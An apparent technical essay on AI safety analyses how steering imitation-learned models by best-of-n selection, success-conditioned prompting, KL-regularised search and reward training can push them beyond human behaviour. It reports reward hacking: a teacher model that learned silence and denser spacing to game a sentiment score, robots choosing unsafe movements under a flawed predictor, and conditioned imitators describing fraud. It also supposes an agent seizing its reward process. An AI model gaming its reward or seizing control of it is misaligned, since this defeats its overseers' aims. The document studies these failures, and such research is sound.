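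In a later exchange, Byrnes asked what would update the weights of such a system. If the updates come from comparing its outputs with a human's, the human has to do the learning first. If they come from a learning rule that the system acquired by imitation, the system can go beyond the human record, but its safety then depends on how that rule changes it. People's aims change over a 20-year career, and nobody has seen how human learning would change them over a thousand years. No human has lived that long, so there is no human behaviour against which to define a limit on either repertoire or optimisation pressure.

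A designer can keep the original argument by updating the imitator only on what people have done, as in the design by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, where the imitator asks a human when it is unsure. The shop's assistant would then learn a better way to price repairs only after a manager had discovered it.

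## Steering an imitator at run time by selection, conditioning and search

A designer who does not want to wait for a manager to discover a better way of pricing repairs can try to get better results from the existing imitator in three ways, without changing its weights. The designer can draw many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, prompt the imitator to predict what a successful person would have done, or add a search that looks ahead and favours human-like actions with good results. The imitator still proposes the actions, but it no longer determines how often each one occurs.

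Marklund and colleagues distinguish consequentialist objectives, which evaluate outcomes, from deontological ones, which evaluate actions directly, and they give imitation as an example of the second. An imitator combines the two when developers train it to act as a manager would and then select among its actions by predicted revenue.

### The best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from the imitator, scores each one and keeps the best. The bicycle shop's assistant did this when it carried out the most lucrative of 1,000 imitated plans.

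Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output. Let F(a) be the probability that one draw from the base distribution scores no higher than output a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the program keeps a when all n draws score no higher than a and at least one of them is a. The probability of this is

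$$B_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n \;\le\; n\,[F(a) - F^-(a)] = n\,H(a).$$

The inequality holds because the nth powers of two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most n times as much as the numbers themselves. More simply, the program can keep a only if it draws a, and it has n chances to draw it. No output becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. If managers would do something ruinous once in a million decisions, a program that picks the best of 1,000 draws would do it at most once in 1,000 decisions, even if the score ranks it above everything else.

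The KL divergence grows much more slowly than this cap. Suppose that every individual output is improbable, as with long texts, and let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given output. The density ratio of that output is then close to nu^(n−1). With n = 1,000, this is nearly 1,000 for the very best outputs, about 370 at the 99.9th percentile and only 0.04 at the 99th. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the program keeps gives

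$$D_{KL} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 1,000 the result is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 12.8 nats. The KL divergence has little more than doubled, but a rare disaster may now be 1,000 times as likely as it was with n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if an imitator answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the score favours "yes", the KL divergence cannot exceed one bit, however large n is. The formula is accurate when even the most likely output has a probability far below 1/n², which for n = 1,000 means far below one in a million. They also prove that the best of n draws beats a single draw at most n/(n+1) of the time. That is 91% for ten draws and 99.9% for 1,000, so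 the first few bits of selection provide most of the possible wins.

### When more samples make the result worse

The cap limits how much harm selection can do, but a designer cannot use it to predict when selection will start to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date. The models that wrote the answers had learned to imitate human demonstrations, so they were imitators in the sense used here. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, used the proxies to select answers, and scored those answers with the gold model.

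With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. On this curve the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 3 nats, for example, a program would reach it with about 54 samples but would need about 440,000 to end up back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

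They also trained models on the proxy's score by reinforcement learning. The curve was then d(α − β log d), and both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence than under best-of-n. A designer therefore cannot tell which of two methods has optimised harder by comparing their KL divergences.

If noise in the proxy met simple assumptions, such as being normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

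Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the cap to explain the fall. Let ε be the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's ordinary outputs. Selecting from n samples can make any output at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected outputs can be as high as nε², and the typical error as high as √n·ε. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error can reach 0.2 with 100 samples. With 2,500 samples it can reach 1, the full width of the scale, so the score guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss does grow at roughly this rate.

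Drawing more samples also raises the chance that one of them is good, so an intermediate n is best. In their general bound, the best n scales roughly as ε^(−2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, so reducing the error to a tenth justifies only about 4.6 times as many samples.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, sets the cap separately from the number of samples. An output's density ratio rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio cannot go much above 1/β, where β is a constant the designer chooses. Drawing more samples makes the program follow the capped distribution more accurately without increasing the selection pressure.

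They tested both methods on maths problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model without selection, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, capped | Advanced maths, best-of-n | Advanced maths, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
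| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

On school maths, the cap helped most with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two best. On advanced maths, it helped most with ARMO-RM and added almost nothing with the weakest scorer. Many of the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error.

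Huang and colleagues judged each method by its average true reward and proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible result even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure when n is well chosen and the scorer ranks most pairs correctly, though it still degrades when n is too large. A win rate is a reasonable measure of a chatbot's quality but a poor measure of safety, because a slightly worse answer and a disaster count as the same loss.

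The ideal n may be very hard to find by testing. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. The program succeeds if the highest score among the right answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones, so with many samples only the upper tails of the two groups matter. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

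$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For instance, suppose right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about 270,000 samples if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, but at about 260 if it is 1.3. A designer who tried only ten samples might well see both scorers improve the answers and not realise that one would fail at about a thousandth as many samples as the other.

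More training data for the scorer helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 pairwise comparisons. The highest gold score across all n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

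Their theory assumes normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by about 40%. Selecting with many more nats than the logarithm of the relevant data cannot raise it at all, and may do harm.

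In all these experiments the same model wrote the answers whatever n was, so its repertoire stayed the same and any fall in accuracy came from selection. But the failures were mild. In the worst case in the table, 13 bits of selection made the model slightly worse at school maths than it was with no selection, whereas the same 13 bits with a good scorer made it considerably better.

### Asking for what a successful person would do

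A designer can also put the selection into the request. Language models continue documents, so the shop owner might write a prompt about a manager who doubled her shop's revenue, and have the model fill in the plan she followed. If p is the probability that a human's output succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

$$H(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{H(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)}{p} \;\le\; \frac{H(a)}{p}.$$

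Conditioning an imitator on a success that has probability p makes no output more than 1/p times as likely as before. If each output either always succeeds or always fails, the KL divergence from the original distribution is exactly log₂(1/p) bits. Asking for a success that people achieve half the time therefore applies one bit of optimisation pressure, while one that they achieve once in a billion attempts applies about 30 bits.

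Armstrong's boxed AI could send only messages that the emulated person had at least a 0.01% chance of sending, which limits the density ratio to 10,000, or about 13 bits. Prompting has no such limit, and changing one adjective in a prompt may raise the pressure from 1 bit to 30. Applying 30 bits with best-of-n would take about a billion samples, and somebody would notice that much computation.

At 30 bits, the bound on harm is useless unless the harm is rarer than one in a billion under the base distribution. The worst case is quite plausible, because people who appear to have achieved something extraordinary have often cheated. Suppose that out of 1,000 managers, 998 are honest and two would falsify their accounts. Each year, 1% of the honest managers double their revenue, and 10% of the dishonest ones claim to have done so. About 2% of the managers who report doubled revenue are then dishonest.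 Now suppose a user prompts the imitator for a hundredfold increase. An honest manager achieves this once in a billion years of trading, and a dishonest one claims it once in 10,000 years. Dishonest managers then make up 99.5% of the reported successes, so an imitator that conditions perfectly will nearly always describe how to falsify the accounts.

Another possible explanation of an extraordinary success is that no human was responsible. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to an advanced AI having written a given document, and that its estimated chance of producing a brilliant proof is one in a billion per attempt for a human and one in a hundred for an AI. Given the proof, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that an AI wrote it. A model asked to continue the document would then predict what that AI would write next, and the prediction would reflect whatever aims the model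 attributes to such an AI. The cap of 1/p still holds relative to the model's own distribution, but that distribution includes an author whose behaviour isn't limited to what humans have been recorded doing.

The designer can add to the prompt that the author was human and that an auditor checked the accounts. For modest requests this should help, because it makes the most probable false explanations less likely. But when honest success has a probability of one in a billion, a false explanation with a probability of one in a million, such as that the auditor took a bribe or that the document is a short story, is still a thousand times more likely.

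In the comment under Houshalter's post, Christiano preferred to train on people's successful attempts. In principle this produces the same distribution as conditioning on success, but real people made the attempts, and somebody can examine how they succeeded before training starts. The number of recorded attempts also limits how strong the selection can be. A set of 10,000 attempts can support at most about 13 bits of selection, and it will almost certainly contain no success that people achieve once in a billion tries.

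Christiano accepted this limit, writing that the technique will not give a good result if a person has no appreciable chance of solving the problem. To go beyond human performance, he favoured bootstrapping, in which existing imitators help people produce better demonstrations for the next imitators.

Houshalter suggested asking instead for what a human would produce after working on the problem for a year. Honest work that ends in partial progress is a correct answer to that request, so the request does not favour fraud as a demand for success does. But few records pair a question with a year of one person's work on it, so the imitator would have to extrapolate.

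### Search around a human policy

In games, a program can look ahead to see where an action leads. Let Q(a) be the value that the search estimates for action a, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. Human-regularised search chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(a)] - \kappa\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,H),$$

where κ is the value the program will give up to stay one nat closer to human play. The best policy has a simple form:

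$$\pi(a) \propto H(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\kappa}.$$

Developers also use this kind of KL penalty when training language models on reward, but here the program applies it at each decision and leaves the imitator's weights unchanged. The program imitates when κ is very large, and as κ approaches zero it always plays the move with the highest estimated value among those that people ever play.

In the following invented chess position, people have three moves to choose from. The last three columns show how often the program plays each one.

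| Move | Human frequency | Chance of winning | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 50% | 68% | 45% | 0.3% |
| Less common | 29% | 60% | 31% | 50% | 16% |
| Strange | 1% | 70% | 1% | 5% | 83% |

A pure imitator wins 53% of the time from this position. With κ at 0.1, the program wins 56% of the time and still mostly plays the moves people play. Lowering κ to 0.02 raises its win rate to 68%, mainly through a move that one person in a hundred would choose. Sampling at a low temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did with their chess networks, would instead favour the most common move.

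Researchers have built players on this principle for chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and all move at once. Chess and Go have two players with opposed interests, and AlphaZero became stronger than any person at both without human games, so the human policy mainly makes a program's style more human, which is useful for a practice opponent. A Diplomacy player's success also depends on what the other six players expect of it. A program that has only played copies of itself may settle on conventions that people do not share, and then do badly among people however deeply it searches. Imitating people can therefore make a Diplomacy program stronger as well as more human.

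These players separate search from imitation better than most comparisons do. Lowering κ step by step raises the optimisation pressure while the human policy and the legal moves stay the same. A researcher can also compare one of these players with a program that searches just as deeply but has never seen a human game. If a player with a moderate κ beats the pure imitator and matches human moves about as often as the imitator does, then some search can be added without losing the human style.

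But such results cannot show what makes an imitator safe. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so the goal has no flaw for a stronger search to exploit, and moves have no side effects, so a designer can lower κ to zero without harming anyone. Agreement with human moves is also measured as an average, which would hardly change if the program made one disastrous move in 10,000. A game would be more informative if researchers gave the search a flawed goal, such as capturing as many pieces as possible, and recorded how far κ could fall before the program started losing games in order to capture pieces.

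The KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. With values between 0 and 1, the formula allows a density ratio of up to e^(1/κ), which is about 22,000 for κ = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ for κ = 0.02. Huang and colleagues point out that their own method limits the ratio far more tightly. Its limit is about 50 for β = 0.02. If the search badly overrates an action that people almost never take, a KL-penalised program may take that action every time.

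### Search with a flawed predictor

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests run-time steering in robotics, where a mistake can do damage. The robot policy, π0.5, turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Policies of this kind learn largely from demonstrations. Every five control steps, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted where each would lead, and the program carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The tasks had constraints, such as keeping away from simulated human hands.

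The researchers then gave the predictor known kinds of error. One version misplaced objects by around ten centimetres, another overestimated how strongly the arm responded, and a third underestimated it. The table shows the results for all 60 cases, with ten runs of each case in each setting. The figures for the flawed predictor combine the three kinds of error.

| | No selection | Best of 75, accurate predictor | Best of 75, flawed predictor |
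|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Constraint violated | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Selection with a flawed predictor still helped slightly overall, but it lost most of the safety gain, and in some tasks it did harm. In one group of human-safety tasks, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect, so the results are evidence that such reversals occur but not that they are common.

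The counts of individual decisions are more systematic. For the version with misplaced objects, the researchers applied a stricter rule to recorded decisions, considering only movements that the predictor judged safe. The rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75. No filter that relied on the same predictions could have caught these movements.

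The policy proposed every movement, and only the number of candidates changed. This is close to the selection experiment suggested earlier, and the result counts against the repertoire explanation. A defender of that explanation can fairly reply that this repertoire was never safe, since the policy violated a constraint in about a tenth of its runs even without selection.

The caps also multiply over a run. A run has up to 200 control steps, and the program chooses at most 40 times, so the density ratio for the whole run is capped at 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵.

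Khattar and colleagues then tried choosing at random among the candidates, strongly favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top one. When the predictor overestimated the arm's response, the best setting they tried cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% and raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. When the predictor misplaced objects, the change made little difference, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. To choose the right setting, a designer would have to know what kind of error the predictor makes, and could then try to correct the predictor directly.

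## Steering an imitator by training it on reward

Picking the best of 1,000 business plans or 75 robot movements doesn't change the imitator that proposed them. Developers can instead change the imitator's weights so that it proposes high-scoring outputs to begin with. They build today's AI agents largely this way, starting with language models trained to predict human text.

### What training samples, scores and updates

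Reinforcement learning repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request from the bicycle shop's owner, and samples several outputs, often eight.
2. A scorer rates each output. The scorer may be a reward model that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks an answer or tests a piece of code.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable.

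Selection compounds because each round starts from the model adjusted in the previous one. If every round trained the model to produce the best of eight samples, an output could become up to eight times as likely in each round, and up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely after ten. Best-of-n sampling would need a billion samples per request to match this. Ten rounds of training need 80 samples for the prompt, and the trained model then needs one per request. But 80 samples will almost certainly not include an output with a probability of one in a billion, so training can make such an output common only by generalising from the outputs it did sample.

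To keep the model close to human behaviour, developers can add the same KL penalty that human-regularised search uses. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(a)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where U is the score, π₀ is the imitator before reward training, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. In effect, the algorithm deducts β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) from the score of each output. With β at 0.1, an output that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.69, so on a scale from 0 to 1 even a perfect output would keep only 0.31.

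According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the trained model's output close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

A limit on the total probability that training may move would be a much worse safeguard than a KL penalty. If the shop's assistant could move 5% of its probability, it would put all 5% on the highest-scoring plan, even one that no manager would follow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that under such a limit only optimal actions gain probability, even when the base distribution is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A KL penalty, by contrast, becomes infinite if training gives any probability to an action that the base distribution rules out.

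### What a small KL budget can buy

However, π₀ is only a model of people, and it gives very few actions a probability of zero. Suppose the shop's manager would never sell her customers' bank details, but the imitator gives selling them a probability of one in 1,000. A trained assistant that sells them one time in 1,000 has a divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the manager. Ordinary imitation training hardly penalises a model for such leftover probability.

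The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could have produced the human's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs, a method called Solomonoff induction. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. Suppose an event E happens for the first time after a history h. For any score v below the best achievable one, there is then a policy π that has an expected score above v and satisfies, in bits,

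$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

Here ξ is the imitator, ξ(h) is the probability it gave to the history, and d is a small constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Neither the amount of training data nor how long the agent will go on acting appears in the bound.

The proof gives every program in the imitator's collection a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it. This takes extra code, whose length Δ is at most the sum on the right-hand side. Since each extra bit halves a program's initial weight, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so data about the human can't change their relative weights. When E happens, twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.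 The imitator therefore gives each course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The density ratio is at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

In the shop, for example, the records may include no manager who ever had a million in the account. They would then be equally consistent with a manager who would carry on as before at that point and one who would start to pursue revenue by any means. If describing the switch takes 50 bits, a budget of 50 bits is enough to allow it permanently. Spread over a million later decisions, that is 0.00005 bits per decision.

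The agent can save its whole budget for when something new happens by imitating the human until then. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

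The theorem poses a problem for the pressure explanation, because 50 bits can be a modest amount of selection. Choosing the best of eight words at each position in a 100-word email takes 300 bits. A budget tight enough to exclude the dangerous policy may therefore exclude a well-written email too. A strict boundary around what the human would do would exclude the policy and still allow the email. A KL penalty only discourages crossing that boundary, and the size of the penalty depends on a model that is uncertain what the human would do.

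The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. It is also a reason to worry only if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that issues it, and they think it fairly plausible that no safe strategy would score as well.

### A teacher who says nothing

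Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and his colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. Mixtral generated a student's lines in a conversation with a teacher. The teacher was also Mixtral, but with a small trained network that adjusted the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). After each completed student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply's sentiment was. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

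A fixed penalty per token did not work because either the teacher found a strategy whose rewards far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers therefore built into the network a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence for the whole conversation, which they describe as more robust than industry practice. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

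With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because the rewards add up, a long run of empty exchanges gives a high total, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit more of them in. The 10-nat limit was too tight for the change of spacing, and the teacher was silent only part of the time.

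Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token had halved. A developer who tracked only divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were closer to the base model.

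The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher "better" | Less optimised teacher more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour routine if the base model would show it in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's apologetic remarks with silence, so they infer that the trained teacher is further from people than from Mixtral. Their inference relies on a guess about the training data, which may well include worksheets with blank lines for each speaker.

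The pressure was low by the measures used for other imitators. Ten nats is about 14 bits, close to the 13 that Armstrong's boxed AI could use. No teacher would produce the whole conversation, but a single empty line is ordinary, so a repertoire of single lines would not have excluded the conversation.

The researchers say that the experiment does not verify one step of their argument, that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward, but it was not simple because of the reward. They also consider both Mixtral and the training too weak to validate the theorem directly. But they think they have shown that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that its demonstrators would not show, and that reward training can find and amplify that behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

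### Measuring the distance from a more cautious imitator

Their proposed remedy keeps the penalty but changes the base distribution to the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of the human is among its plausible models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so any policy within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the human.

In the earlier example, one plausible model of the manager gave fake reviews a probability of 5% and the other gave them zero. An imitator that averages the two gives 2.5%, so an assistant that always bought fake reviews would diverge from it by 5.3 bits. The same assistant would diverge infinitely from the cautious imitator, which never buys them without asking. A penalty on divergence from the cautious imitator therefore rules out actions that imitator would never take and limits how strongly reward can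 select among the rest, so the remedy draws on both explanations.

The design may leave the system with no permissible action, so it has to be free to do nothing and ask a person instead. It also gives up the best achievable performance, because avoiding radically inhuman behaviour limits what a superhuman system can do. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because the cautious imitator is not yet feasible to run. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to substitute a group of separately trained models without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

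### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail when the base distribution copies the human perfectly, because KL divergence is an average. The danger depends on the tail of the distribution of proxy scores, which is heavy if extreme scores become rarer more slowly than exponentially.

Suppose a human-like output scores above t with probability 1/t³. Outputs scoring above 1,000 are then one in a billion. If training raises their share to 1%, the average score rises by more than 10, while the model's KL divergence from the original imitator is only 0.15 nats. If training instead raises the share of outputs scoring above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average still rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

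Kwa and colleagues prove that the same trick works for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores. Some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily low KL divergence from the base model. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, true performance need not rise above the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the term means only that the apparent gain is worthless, and whether anyone is harmed depends on what the overrated outputs do.

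The density ratio in the example is ten million for outputs above 1,000 and ten trillion for outputs above a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could produce outputs above 1,000 at most once in a million times.

Light tails give a more hopeful result. If true performance and the proxy's error are independent and both have light tails, and true performance has no upper limit, then the best policy's true performance grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. Kwa and colleagues also show that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the same split between heavy and light tails appears when a designer accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. The split therefore does not come from KL divergence.

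They then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from its base by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score, too little to make the strategy worthwhile. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

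In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment, true performance fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the reward model's errors were not independent of quality, so outputs that exploit a reward model also tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reward training has worked as well as it has.

Profit is a more worrying score than a reward model's rating, because financial returns are known to have heavy tails. A designer can cap the reward, but a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to avoid a huge loss. A program that only marks answers right or wrong produces a score that cannot have a heavy tail. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues can still apply to such a score, because it already assumes scores between 0 and 1.

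### Whether training extends the repertoire

Many developers now train models on such right-or-wrong scores, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do.

They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it within k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

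*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found something close to this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

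Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers on two competition problems. The researchers concluded that training drew on reasoning the base model already had.

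In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) more strictly tested ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual and whose developers had argued that it substantially expands reasoning in less familiar subjects. They counted individual problems solved, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. The second version of the ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 problems, while 48 were solved only by the ProRL model and 175 only by the base model. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL version raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, that version still led at the largest number of attempts shown, so the training did expand its reasoning somewhat.

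Imitation did more to widen the repertoire than training on reward. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths problems, either by fine-tuning it on example solutions or by training it on reward. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems the model solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reward training reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could learn new reasoning by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

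Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model whose pass@256 falls may still have learned something. Training often uses eight samples per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which makes the chance of success within 256 attempts almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and make it fail on other problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary training, while the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

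They then trained mainly on problems with no correct samples yet. On these problems, training can only lower the probability of the sampled wrong answers, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not sampled. The table compares this selective training with GRPO, a standard method.

| Benchmark and attempts | Base model | GRPO | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1 attempt | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
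| MATH-500, 256 attempts | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, 1 attempt | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain there amounts to three problems. A model may also be able to solve a problem that it failed 256 times. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail 256 attempts in a row about 77% of the time.

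Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the model learned before reward training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reward training taught models to combine skills they had learned separately, and the trained models still outperformed the originals at up to 512 attempts. When a model had already memorised the combined task, it matched its reward-trained version by 32 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reward training started directly from a pretrained model, but little or no gain in pass@k at large k when the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions.

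What a model can learn also depends on how it is rewarded. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that base models always failed. The models suddenly mastered them when training gave partial credit first and later switched to right-or-wrong scores, but they still failed on new problems that needed a fundamentally different approach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside sources of exploration, ordinary RLVR mainly reweights what the model already samples. These findings are compatible if partial credit, or practice with component skills, gives training something to reweight on the way to a solution that the base model would almost never produce in one step.

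The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new solution, since the base model already gives every output some probability. Raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two takes 19 bits of optimisation, and the solution will nearly always seem new in a test that samples the base model 256 times.

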